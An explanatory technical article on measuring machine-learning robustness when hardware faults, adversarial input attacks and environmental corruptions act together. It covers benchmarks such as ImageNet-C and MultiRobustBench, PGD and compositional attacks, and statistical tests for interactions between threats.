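# Testing machine-learning robustness against combined hardware, input and environmental threats

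## What are hardware, input and environmental threats, and how is each tested alone?

Robustness is a trained model's ability to keep giving correct outputs under conditions that differ from those of its training. Testers measure it by disturbing the model or its input in a controlled way and counting how many outputs are still correct. Most of this work concerns neural networks that classify images, and most tests apply one kind of disturbance at a time. Combined testing applies several because a deployed system can encounter several at once. For example, a car's camera may photograph a road sign that someone has altered, through fog, while the chip that processes the image reads a wrong value from its memory.

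A *threat* here is anything, accidental or deliberate, that can make a trained model's output wrong while the model is in use. Environmental threats change the scene or what the sensor records of it, input threats change the digital data on their way to the model, and hardware threats change the stored numbers or the arithmetic of the machine that runs the model. An *attack* is a threat that an adversary chooses in order to cause an error, so testers measure its worst-case effect. A *corruption* is a degradation of the input that nobody chose, such as fog, blur or sensor noise, and testers usually measure its average effect. A *hardware fault* is a wrong value in the memory or computation that runs the model, such as a flipped bit (a stored 0 that becomes a 1, or the reverse).

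A model is robust only to particular kinds of change. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) notes that a claim of robustness is hard to assess without knowing which changes it covers and how much loss of performance is tolerable. The paper's definition covers only changes to the input data. Hardware faults change the model instead, so a combined test needs a broader definition of threat.

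### One image, from scene to output

When a car's camera points at a stop sign, the first place something can go wrong is the scene itself. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention a model trained on traffic-sign images from an area where it rarely snows. Heavy snow on a sign would give that model an image unlike any in its training set. People can also alter a scene on purpose, for example by putting sunglasses on a face that a face detector has to find.

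Frost, motion blur and electronic noise in dim light degrade the camera's picture. An adversary can also attack through the camera. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) cites a 2019 attack by Li, Schmidt and Kolter that uses stickers on the camera.

The picture, now a grid of numbers, usually passes through preprocessing, such as a smoothing filter, before it reaches the model. An attack's strength depends heavily on whether the adversary alters the image before or after this step. Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that published attacks had traditionally assumed access to the preprocessed image, which is hard to get in practice. They applied four attacks before the filter instead, as if the camera were compromised, and tried two simple averaging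 filters. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the model's five best guesses, rose from 10% to 89% by their summary. Heavier smoothing lowered it again because the filter began to remove features the classifier needs. An adversary can also recover some of the attack's lost strength by accounting for the filter when computing the attack. This is an *adaptive attack*, one that the tester computes against the model as it will run in the test, with its faults, conditions and defences in place.

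The chip then stores the image in memory, alongside the network's weights (the numbers that the network learned in training), and computes the layers by multiplying and adding. Errors can occur in the stored image, the weights, the intermediate results or the multiplying units. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) compared some of these places in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With one bit in a thousand flipped, the test error of one of their networks rose from 4.96% to 5.39% when the flips were in the weights and to 10.80% when they were in the stored image.

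The three domains overlap slightly. For example, a flipped bit in a stored image is a hardware fault, but it looks like noise to the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists bit errors as a cause of impulse noise, the scattered bright and dark specks that its benchmark treats as an ordinary image corruption. A sensible convention is to classify each threat by where the wrong value arises.

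### Where a threat enters, and who causes it

Common classifications of robustness threats mix where a threat enters the system with whether it is intentional. MLSysBook's *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, groups robustness problems into systemic hardware failures, malicious manipulation and environmental change. Two of these categories describe where a problem enters and the other describes motive, so a memory bit that an attacker flips belongs under both hardware failures and malicious manipulation. Hardware engineers distinguish threats by intent. *Reliability and Security of AI Hardware*, by Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues, uses *reliability* for protection from unintended faults and *security* for protection from intentional threats.

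A bit flip can result from an accident, a design choice or an attack, so what fails and what caused it are separate questions. A high-energy particle can flip a bit by chance. A designer may accept bit flips by lowering a chip's supply voltage to save energy, since the rate of bit errors rises exponentially as the voltage falls below a safe minimum. Stutz and colleagues aimed to make networks tolerate these errors. An attacker can also lower the voltage to cause errors, or use Rowhammer, a technique that accesses rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from adjacent cells.

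*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics processor, an NVIDIA A6000. The attack flipped eight bits across four banks of the processor's memory, and a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of image classifiers by 56% to 80%. The damaging flip hit the top exponent bit of a weight in 16-bit floating-point format. For a typical weight smaller than 1, setting that bit multiplies the value by 65,536. The attack required the attacker to run programs on the same processor as the victim, and the memory's error correction to be switched off.

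Bit flips chosen by an attacker do far more damage per flip than random ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Stutz and colleagues, the network had 5.5 million weights of 8 bits each, so a random bit error rate of 1% flipped about 440,000 bits. This raised test error from 4.32% to an average of 32.05%. Before the researchers hardened their networks against such attacks, an adversary could push test error above 90%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes, with 320 flips. They therefore reported the average over 50 random patterns for random flips and the worst result from 80 runs of the attack for chosen flips.

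### Attacks on the input

An attack test begins with a *threat budget*, a limit on how much the adversary may change the input. For images, the budget is usually a bound on a norm, which measures the size of the change. The most common choice, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. If the adversary changes an image x to x + δ, the budget is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so each pixel value may rise or fall by at most ε. A change within this budget is called a *norm-bounded perturbation*.

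Within the budget the tester looks for the change that hurts the model most. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as both a test and a training method. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets worse for the true label y, and θ stands for the weights. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the edge of the budget. Practical implementations also keep pixel values within the valid range. The search starts from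 a random point inside the budget and runs for a set number of steps, and a careful tester repeats it from several starting points. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly after every run.

A network's measured accuracy under PGD depends on the number of steps and restarts. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to withstand changes of ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits and 95.6% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step. PGD lowered it to 93.2% with 40 steps, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, their network's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. A PGD result is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, since a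 better search might find more errors. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the gap is small. For a handful of images, they started the search from 100,000 random points each, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They did not rule out rare, isolated points with much higher loss.

Choosing the budget takes as much care as designing the search. The same researchers point out that an adversary who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which no classifier could label correctly. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a result that reflects the weakness of its attack more than the robustness of the model.

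PGD is still in use. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) describes FGSM and PGD as standard benchmarks and uses the 2017 MNIST settings unchanged for training (40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3). Variants such as Auto-PGD, which needs no hand-set parameters, are now used alongside PGD.

### Corruptions from the environment

A corruption test needs a representative sample of bad conditions. It doesn't need gradients, because conditions such as fog aren't chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses. The usual source of test images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects,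 such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five *severity levels*, which makes 75 test conditions. By convention, level 0 means no corruption. The software generates a new fog pattern for each image, so conditions vary within a level, as they do outdoors.

Corruptions differ in difficulty, and a plain average would let the hardest ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early and rather fragile network. For a corruption c, let E(s,c) be the error rate of the model at severity s, and A(s,c) the error rate of AlexNet. The corruption error is

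CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. By this measure AlexNet scores 100%. ResNet-50, a later and much better network, scores 76.7%, with 57% for brightness and 89% for glass blur. Part of that gain comes simply from its lower error on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. A second score, relative mCE, subtracts the clean error before dividing, and on that score Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

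Under the protocol, researchers should not train on the test corruptions, because the aim is to estimate performance under conditions new to the model. The benchmark's coverage is limited. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C has no occlusions, translations or rotations. The conditions are also not perfectly isolated. The benchmark stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Ben Braiek and Khomh still include the mean corruption error among the metrics in their 2024 primer, along with a simpler ratio, accuracy under the perturbation divided by clean accuracy (the share of undisturbed inputs that the fault-free model gets right). The ratio doesn't need AlexNet as a baseline and works for any threat.

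### Faults in the hardware

Hardware rarely fails when testers need it to, so they use *fault injection*, deliberately putting wrong values into the system and watching the output. Faults differ in duration. A transient fault is a passing disturbance, typically a bit flip from a particle strike. A permanent fault lasts until someone replaces the part, and is commonly modelled as a stuck-at fault, a value that remains 0 or 1 regardless of what the circuit writes. Intermittent faults come and go. According to MLSysBook, transient faults are about a thousand times as frequent as permanent ones in modern systems. To reflect the difference in duration, a test should keep a permanent fault in place for the whole test set but inject a transient one during only some inferences.

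Even a few permanent faults can greatly reduce a neural network's accuracy. In *Robust Computing for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Hanif, Khalid and colleagues simulated a chip modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Unit, which had a 256 × 256 grid of units that multiply and add. They inserted stuck-at faults and ran a speech-recognition network on the chip. Four faulty units out of 65,536 lowered accuracy from 74.13% to 39.69%, and 16 or more lowered it to almost zero. The chip reuses each unit for many weights, so one faulty unit can affect many calculations. Some of the faults also struck the high-order bits of the results, where errors are largest.

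Most tests set a *fault rate*, the share of bits or weights that go wrong, and pick the locations at random. Each set of locations is a *fault map*, and a single rate allows an enormous number of maps. Stutz and colleagues draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each bit and flip the bit if the number is at most the fault rate p. If the tester keeps the same draws and raises p, the earlier faults remain and new ones are added, as happens in real memory when the voltage drops.

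A result from one map can be misleading. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed map at a rate of 2.5%, its test error was 7.41% on that map but 61.59% on random maps at the same rate. Dangarikar and Merkel saw a similar spread with permanent faults. With 40% of the weights in an unpruned MNIST network stuck at zero, accuracy on clean digits averaged 70.41%, with a standard deviation of 31.10 percentage points over five runs. They attributed the spread to the particular pattern of faulty weights, though their runs also began from different random initialisations. Five runs are too few to estimate the average reliably when results vary this much.

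Methods of injecting hardware faults trade ease against realism. The easiest is to alter weights or activations in software. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) names *TensorFI*, which does this for programs written in the TensorFlow library, as a tool for reliability assessment. Gnad and colleagues caution that bit flips at this level represent memory corruption at most and ignore how the chip distributes the work. Simulating the circuit is more faithful, but a detailed simulation of one network layer on a graphics processor might take up to 10,000 days. For the most realistic tests, testers put the actual chip in a neutron beam, feed it known inputs and compare each output with the correct one. Gnad and colleagues sort their own beam-test results into tolerable silent corruptions (the numbers change but the answer does not), critical ones (the answer changes) and crashes. They found that error correction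 in memory reduced silent corruptions to 10–40% of the unprotected rate, but some critical errors remained because the correction does not cover the computing units.

### What each test leaves out

Every one of these protocols gets a clean measurement by switching the other threats off.

| Test | What the tester varies | What stays fixed | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (PGD) | Pixel values, within a budget ε | Fault-free hardware, undegraded source images | Accuracy in the worst case found |
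| Corruption (ImageNet-C) | Type and severity of the degradation | Fault-free hardware, no adversary | Average error relative to AlexNet |
| Fault injection | Fault rate and fault map | Clean inputs | Average error over maps, or the worst case if an adversary picks the bits |

The scores have different scales and meanings, so they can't simply be added. One score also can't substitute for another. The 2019 study of adversarial and common perturbations cites earlier proof that a network can resist random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

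### Union tests and composite tests

An evaluation can cover several threats in two ways. In a *union test*, the tester applies each threat separately, and an input counts as passed only if the model withstands all of them. In a *composite test*, the tester applies the threats to the same inference at the same time.

Take five images, a fixed level of fog and one fixed fault map. The results below are invented for illustration.

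| Image | Fog alone | Faults alone | Fog and faults together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right |
| B | right | right | wrong |
| C | right | right | wrong |
| D | wrong | right | wrong |
| E | right | wrong | right |

Accuracy is 80% under fog alone and under faults alone. The union test passes images A, B and C, for an accuracy of 60%, while the composite test passes A and E, for 40%. Image B shows the typical reason for the difference. Suppose the model scores the right class 3 points above the runner-up, and fog and faults each reduce that lead by 2 points. The model is still right by 1 point under either threat alone, but wrong by 1 point under both. On image E the errors cancel, which is less common but can happen when a fault pushes the scores one way and fog pushes them the other.

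A union score is therefore not a reliable estimate of performance under simultaneous threats. When the threats have fixed strengths, it can be too high or too low. But if an adversary controls every threat and can set any of them to zero, the true worst-case accuracy cannot exceed the union score, because the composite test includes each single attack as a special case. The measured accuracy can still exceed the union score if the search for the joint attack is poor.

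Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment is a composite test of the hardware and input domains. They set a growing share of weights to zero and, at each fault level, measured accuracy on clean digits and on digits perturbed by FGSM and PGD. Each combination of levels, such as 40% faults with ε = 0.3, is one *configuration* of the test. The experiment did not include weather or sensor noise, so the environmental domain stayed at level 0.

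## How can one tell whether two threats interact?

The basic test measures accuracy in four configurations: no threat (r0), threat A alone (rA), threat B alone (rB), and both together (rAB). The tester keeps everything else the same. Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design. A and B can be any pair of threats, such as fog and a set of faulty weights, or blur and noise.

An *interaction* is a difference between rAB and the accuracy that the single-threat results predict, so the tester first needs a prediction. The additive prediction assumes that each threat costs the same number of percentage points whether or not the other is present:

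rA + rB − r0

The multiplicative prediction assumes instead that each threat preserves the same share of the correct answers:

rA × rB / r0

Suppose r0 = 0.95, rA = 0.90 and rB = 0.80. Threat A lowers accuracy by 5 points and B lowers it by 15, so the additive prediction is 0.75. A preserves 94.7% of the baseline accuracy and B preserves 84.2%, so the multiplicative prediction is 0.758. If the measured rAB is 0.60, the two threats together lower accuracy by about 15 points more than either prediction.

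If the two threats' effects simply add, rAB in this example is 0.75. A common shortcut would wrongly report this as an interaction, because it counts any combination that is worse than each threat alone, which here means any rAB below 0.80. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the shortcut misleads. The paper studies bias in language models against people who hold two marginalised identities, but the statistical problem is the same. In 150 synthetic datasets with no interactions and 738 tested subgroups each, the shortcut combined with a standard significance test flagged an average of 66.1 subgroups per dataset, all of them false positives. A test against an additive prediction flagged an average of 0.09 per dataset.

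With three threats the full design has eight configurations. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which varies the format, persona and urgency of prompts, defines its three-way interaction as the combined result minus the clean result and the three single effects. That figure also includes any interactions between pairs. To isolate an effect that appears only when all three threats are active, the tester has to remove the pairs as well:

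rABC − rAB − rAC − rBC + rA + rB + rC − r0

### The scale can reverse the verdict

When both threats are severe, the two predictions can disagree about the direction of an interaction. If r0 = 1, rA = rB = 0.5 and rAB = 0.15, the model does better than the additive prediction of 0 but worse than the multiplicative prediction of 0.25. The gap between the predictions is always (r0 − rA)(r0 − rB) / r0, which is under one percentage point in the first example and 25 percentage points in this one.

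The same reversal occurs in real data. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot-control model, OpenVLA-OFT, on simulated tasks while changing the camera position, the lighting, the robot's starting pose and three other conditions, singly and in pairs. These are all environmental threats in a broad sense, and the experiment included no attacks or hardware faults. The success rate was 57.3% with a moved camera, 39.1% with a changed starting pose and 19.05% with both. Without perturbations, the model scored 97.1% in the paper's main experiment. Using that score as the baseline, the additive prediction for both changes together is −0.7% and the multiplicative prediction is 23.1%. The robot did much better than the additive prediction and somewhat worse than the multiplicative one.

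Fei and colleagues conclude that perturbations compound one another. They measure the covariance of the two perturbations among successful runs, which is zero exactly when rAB = rA × rB / r0, so their conclusion applies to a multiplicative scale. All 15 pairs do worse than predicted on that scale, but eight do better than predicted on the additive scale, using the same clean rate of 97.1%.

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction *removable* if some change of scale makes it disappear. One of their examples is a study of lung cancer in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2 and the two together by 43.1. The combined factor would be 30.9 if the excess risks added and 221.3 if the risks multiplied. The observed factor was statistically compatible with the first but well below the second. There is rarely a biological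 reason to prefer one scale, but the purpose of this study favoured the additive one. Its investigators wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to stop smoking, which depends on the number of extra cases.

The same reasoning suggests an additive scale for predicting how many extra errors a combination will cause. A multiplicative scale suits threats that act like successive filters, with the second removing a share of what the first left. The tester should choose the scale before seeing rAB and publish all four accuracies so that others can redo the calculation. Changing the scale cannot remove a reversal of direction, such as when a fault map lowers accuracy on clear images but raises it in fog.

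Some interactions arise only because accuracy reduces a continuous score to right or wrong. In the earlier example of fog and faults, each threat took 2 points off a 3-point lead. Their effects on the lead add up, but the model is right under either threat alone and wrong under both together, so there is an interaction in accuracy. Rahul and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rounded their synthetic answers to a questionnaire scale. Their additive test then raised at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets, against a target of 5%. A tester who has the model's scores can run the same two-by-two test on the lead.

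### Failures overlap

Suppose 90% of inputs survive threat A alone and 80% survive threat B alone. If the failures do not overlap, 10% fail under A, a different 20% fail under B, and 70% survive both separate tests. If every input that fails under A also fails under B, 80% survive both. A union test must therefore give a result between 70% and 80%. A composite test could fall outside that range, giving 60% if the threats reinforce each other, or more than 80% if their errors cancel.

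The additive prediction subtracts an input twice if it fails under both threats separately, although it can fail only once in the composite test. Suppose the clean model gets all 100 inputs right, A breaks 10, B breaks 20, and 8 inputs are broken by both. The additive prediction is 70% accuracy. If the composite test breaks exactly the 22 inputs that at least one threat broke alone, accuracy is 78%. The 8-point difference comes from counting the 8 shared inputs twice, but it could be mistaken for one threat protecting inputs from the other.

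*What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) gives an extreme example from robotics. It estimates how much removing particular corruptions would lower a robot policy's risk of failure. For OpenVLA under changed lighting and a changed camera view, removing the lighting change lowers the risk by 0.04, removing the view change lowers it by 0.19, and removing both lowers it by 0.86. Either corruption alone is nearly enough to make the robot fail, so removing only one achieves little. In the notation used here, rAB is about 0.63 above the additive prediction. This gap is not evidence of robustness, since the robot usually fails when both corruptions are present.

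Overlap probably also explains part of the results in *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested four multimodal models on four types of combination of damaged text, images and audio. The tests included no attacks or hardware faults. All 16 average results were better than the additive prediction, though five of the differences were not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash beat the prediction by 11.5 points with damaged text and images and by 22.6 points with all three damaged, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus beat it by only 0.9 and 2.6 points. Every combination still lowered accuracy below the clean level.

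Shared difficulty can also make the multiplicative prediction wrong, even when the threats act independently on each input. For example, if half the images are easy and always survive either threat, and the other half are hard and have a 50% chance of surviving each, then 75% survive A and 75% survive B, so the multiplicative prediction is 56.25%. Under both threats together, all of the easy half and a quarter of the hard half survive, for a total of 62.5%. The difference equals the covariance, across images, between the chances of surviving A and surviving B.

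### The independence test in TestifAI

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, base a formal test on the multiplicative idea. Their framework, TestifAI, applies combinations of perturbations, such as blur, brightness and zoom for images or typos and synonyms for text, each at several severity levels. It does not cover gradient-based attacks or hardware faults. They reason that if perturbations act independently, single-perturbation results are enough to predict the result of every combination. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three single perturbations, the predicted accuracy under all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

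To check the assumption, TestifAI compares predictions with measurements for pairs of perturbations. For each configuration σ, let rσ be the predicted accuracy, r̂σ the measured accuracy and N the number of inputs. The test statistic is

χ² = Σ (r̂σ − rσ)² / [rσ(1 − rσ) / N]

Each term in the sum is the difference between measurement and prediction, divided by the standard error expected from N independent inputs and then squared. For a prediction of 0.72 and a measurement of 0.68 on 1,000 images, the term is 7.9; by chance alone, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. If the assumptions hold, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per configuration, and a large sum is evidence of interaction. For pairs of threats that pass the test, the framework can predict their combined effect by multiplying. For the rest, it trains a model to predict untested combinations.

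The product rule leaves out clean accuracy. If two perturbations were so weak that they changed nothing, the paper's object detector would keep its clean accuracy of 82.2% under each one and under both together, but the product rule predicts 0.822 × 0.822, or 67.6%, for the combination. With the paper's 1,000 test images, this one configuration would add about 98 to χ², which would look like overwhelming evidence that two harmless perturbations protect against each other. The problem remains even when clean accuracy is high. The digit classifier has a clean accuracy of 98.4%, so the product rule is off by only 1.6 points, but with 10,000 test images the configuration would still add about 81 to χ².

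Dividing by r0 once for every perturbation after the first corrects this. With a clean accuracy r0 of 0.95, the prediction for the three perturbations above becomes 0.504 / 0.95², or 0.558.

The second weakness is that TestifAI applies every configuration to the same inputs. An unusually hard set of images lowers many of the measured accuracies at once, whereas the chi-square distribution assumes independent errors. A design with three perturbations at five levels each has 75 pairwise configurations, and the 5% threshold for χ² is about 96. If the 75 errors were perfectly correlated, the sum would exceed the threshold about 26% of the time with no interaction present. Real correlations are weaker than that. The predictions also come from the same images as the measurements, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of the sampling error, which has the opposite effect. The formula ignores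 this and treats the predictions as exact. The p-value could therefore be too small or too large.

### Comparing results input by input

Reusing inputs is good practice as long as the analysis takes it into account. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why, for two models that answer the same questions. The variance of the difference between their average scores is

[Var(sA) + Var(sB) − 2 Cov(sA, sB)] / n

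where sA and sB are the scores on a question and n is the number of questions. Scores usually have a positive covariance because some questions are hard for both models. Subtracting question by question removes much of that shared variation.

The method extends directly to four configurations. For each input, score a correct answer as 1 and an error as 0, and calculate

d = sAB − sA − sB + s0

The average of d over all inputs equals the additive interaction, and the spread of d gives the interaction's standard error. Suppose the first example (0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60) used 1,000 inputs and the failures are nested, so that an input that fails in a milder configuration also fails in every harsher one. Then d is +1 for 5% of inputs, −1 for 20% and 0 for the rest. The interaction is −15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −18 to −12. Treating the four accuracies as coming from separate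 sets of inputs would give a wider interval, from −19.5 to −10.5.

The tester can also estimate the uncertainty with the *bootstrap*. A program draws n inputs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keeps the four results for each input together. It then recalculates the interaction, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. The bootstrap also works for the multiplicative interaction, which isn't an average over inputs.

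McNemar's test, the standard paired test for right-or-wrong outcomes, compares only two conditions and counts only the inputs on which they disagree. Comparing rA with rAB in this way shows whether adding B does harm, but not whether A and B interact. The test can also compare a union test with a composite test, since each gives one pass or fail per input. In the earlier five-image example, 60% of the images passed the union test and 40% passed the composite test. The two tests disagreed on three images, two in one direction and one in the other. The exact p-value is 1.0, so the 20-point difference is no evidence of a real difference between the tests.

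Larger tests can also be too small to detect real differences reliably. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two methods on 200 questions, and exactly one method was right on 35 of them. It calculates that such a test could reliably detect only a difference of 8.3 points or more. Bootstrapping does not solve the problem when there are too few of these disagreements. *Lost in the Request* (2026) warns that it can then treat a handful of events as a stable average and give p-values that are too small.

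Inputs may also come in groups, such as frames from one video. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robot study with three repeated comparisons for each starting scene, resamples whole scenes to keep the repeats together.

Hardware tests have another source of shared random variation, the fault map. If every image is tested with the same map, resampling the images can't show how the interaction would vary with other maps. The spread between maps can be very large, as the earlier results on faulty weights suggest. The tester should therefore use many maps, apply the same ones with and without the second threat, and resample maps as well as images.

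Testing many pairs produces false alarms even when each test is sound. With 75 configurations and a 5% threshold, about four would look significant by chance. Kang and colleagues use the Holm correction, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

### The floor at chance accuracy

A classifier that guesses at random among ten equally common classes is still right 10% of the time. Suppose a model's accuracy is 95% on clean images, 30% under heavy fog, 25% under many random faults and 10% under both. The additive prediction is −40% and the multiplicative one is 7.9%. The model is only guessing under both threats, but because 10% is higher than both predictions, the fog appears to have protected it from the faults.

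A simple correction applies the multiplicative rule to the accuracy above chance. With c for the chance level, the prediction becomes

c + (rA − c)(rB − c) / (r0 − c)

In this example the prediction is 13.5%, so the measured 10% is now slightly worse. That isn't strong evidence of compounding either, because no interaction could have lowered the result by more than 3.5 points before it reached chance. Repeating the test at lower severity, where the prediction is well above chance, would be more informative.

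Ecologists have a similar problem when they study organisms under several kinds of stress. *Reconciling Variability in Multiple Stressor Effects Using Environmental Performance Curves* replaces negative predictions of growth with zero, to avoid a bias towards finding that stressors weaken each other. The equivalent for a classifier is to raise any predicted accuracy below chance to the chance level. This prevents false reports that one threat weakens another, but it can't recover an interaction hidden by the floor at chance level.

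The practical floor may be higher than random guessing. Kang and colleagues gave their models only the questions and answer options, without the accompanying media, and the models still scored between 28% and 38%. The floor is much lower for robots, whose success fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames. A blank-input test is an easy way to find the floor before choosing severity levels.

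An adversary can push accuracy below chance by steering the model towards wrong answers, as the chosen bit flips on CIFAR-10 described earlier did. When a combination includes a strong attack, the lowest possible accuracy is therefore zero, and the correction for guessing no longer applies.

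## How are attacks and environmental corruptions of the input tested together?

A model trained to resist one type of image alteration may fail under another, so testers often run several attacks separately and combine the results. The *average score* is the mean accuracy over the attack types. The *worst-case score* is the lowest accuracy under any single type. The *union score* is the share of images the model classifies correctly under every type. If accuracy is 70% under small pixel changes and 50% under colour changes, the average score is 60%, the worst-case score is 50% and the union score is between 20% and 50%.

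The average score suits attacks that occur with known frequencies. The worst-case score suits an adversary who has to use one type of attack on every image, and the union score suits one who can pick the most damaging type for each image.

### Nine attack types at twenty strengths

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. Three types limit the pixel changes by different norms. The others recolour pixels, shift their positions slightly, warp the image elastically, alter its JPEG encoding (in two variants) or limit the change by a measure of perceived similarity. The benchmark applies each attack separately and includes no weather effects or hardware faults.

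Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies are hard to compare. For an attack P and a model h, the *competitiveness ratio* is

CR(h, P) = 100 × acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

where acc* is the best accuracy that any model could reach under P. Nobody knows that value. Dai and colleagues substitute the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, that they trained specifically against P. One leaderboard ranks models by their average ratio over the attacks and another by their lowest.

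The best average ratio was 67.76 and the best minimum was 3.30. Since acc* cannot exceed 100%, a minimum of 3.30 means that some attack cut the model's accuracy to 3.3% or less, on a task where guessing gives 10%. The minimum depends heavily on the strongest attack in the set, so it doesn't show that these models fail at moderate strengths. Longer training raised the average but lowered the minimum, and only elastic warping caused the drop.

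The *stability constant* measures how abruptly accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty:

SC(h) = max |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

P₁ is an attack used in the model's training, and P₂ is any attack in the test. The difficulty s(P) is the error rate of a ResNet-18 trained against P, and the maximum is taken only over pairs whose difficulties differ by at most 3 percentage points. Suppose the difficulty is 30% for P₁ and 32% for P₂, and the model's accuracy drops from 60% under P₁ to 50% under P₂. The ratio for that pair is 10 / 2 = 5. Lower values are better.

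In practice the constant is erratic. The model with the best average ratio has a stability constant of 1,901. Accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so the two attacks that produced this value can differ in difficulty by no more than about 0.05 points. A tiny measurement error in s could therefore change the constant greatly. The constant also favours models trained on few attacks, because they have fewer pairs to compare. One model trained on 0.55% of the attacks had a constant of only 1.75.

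### Several attacks on the same image

A benchmark of separate attacks can't reveal what happens when an adversary changes the colours of an image, rotates it and adds noise. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, built a composite attack for this purpose. It has six components, each with its own threat budget:

| Component | Permitted change |
|---|---|
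| Hue | Any rotation of the colour wheel |
| Saturation | Multiply by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | Add −0.2 to 0.2, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 |
| Contrast | Multiply by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | Up to 10° either way |
| Pixel noise | Up to 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

The first five resemble changes of lighting or camera position, but they count as attacks because an adversary chooses them.

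1. Choose a sequence for the components and a random starting strength for each.
2. Apply the first component and adjust its strength in ten gradient steps to raise the model's loss.
3. Pass the altered image to the next component and repeat, until all six have acted.
4. If the model is still right, improve the sequence and try again, for up to five rounds.

Each gradient step is a version of PGD in which the variable is an angle or a factor:

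δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign( ∂L/∂δₜ ) )

The clip operation keeps the strength δ within its permitted range. The step size α depends on the width of that range. For rotation, α is 2.5°, so ten steps are enough to cross the full 20° range.

Six components can act in 720 sequences, too many to try for every image, so Hsiung and colleagues use gradients to choose the sequence. They give every component a weight at every position, with the weights for each position and each component adding up to 1. At each position, they blend the outputs of all six components in proportion to these weights. The gradient of the loss on the blended image with respect to the weights indicates which placements would increase the loss most. After each update to the weights, the algorithm rescales them and converts them into a definite sequence.

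This search makes the attack much stronger. A CIFAR-10 network trained against pixel noise kept 10.8% accuracy when the six components acted in random sequences, but only 3.7% when the algorithm chose the sequence. Testing with random sequences would therefore have overstated the network's worst-case accuracy almost threefold.

In ImageNet experiments with two attack components, Hsiung and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when pixel noise came last. They attacked a network trained against pixel noise and measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack turned into errors. The rate was 58.2% when a contrast change came before the noise and 48.8% when the contrast change came after. For hue changes, the rates were 72.3% and 64.6%. The order may matter because noise added last is computed for the image the model receives, while noise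 added first is computed for an image that the next component then alters.

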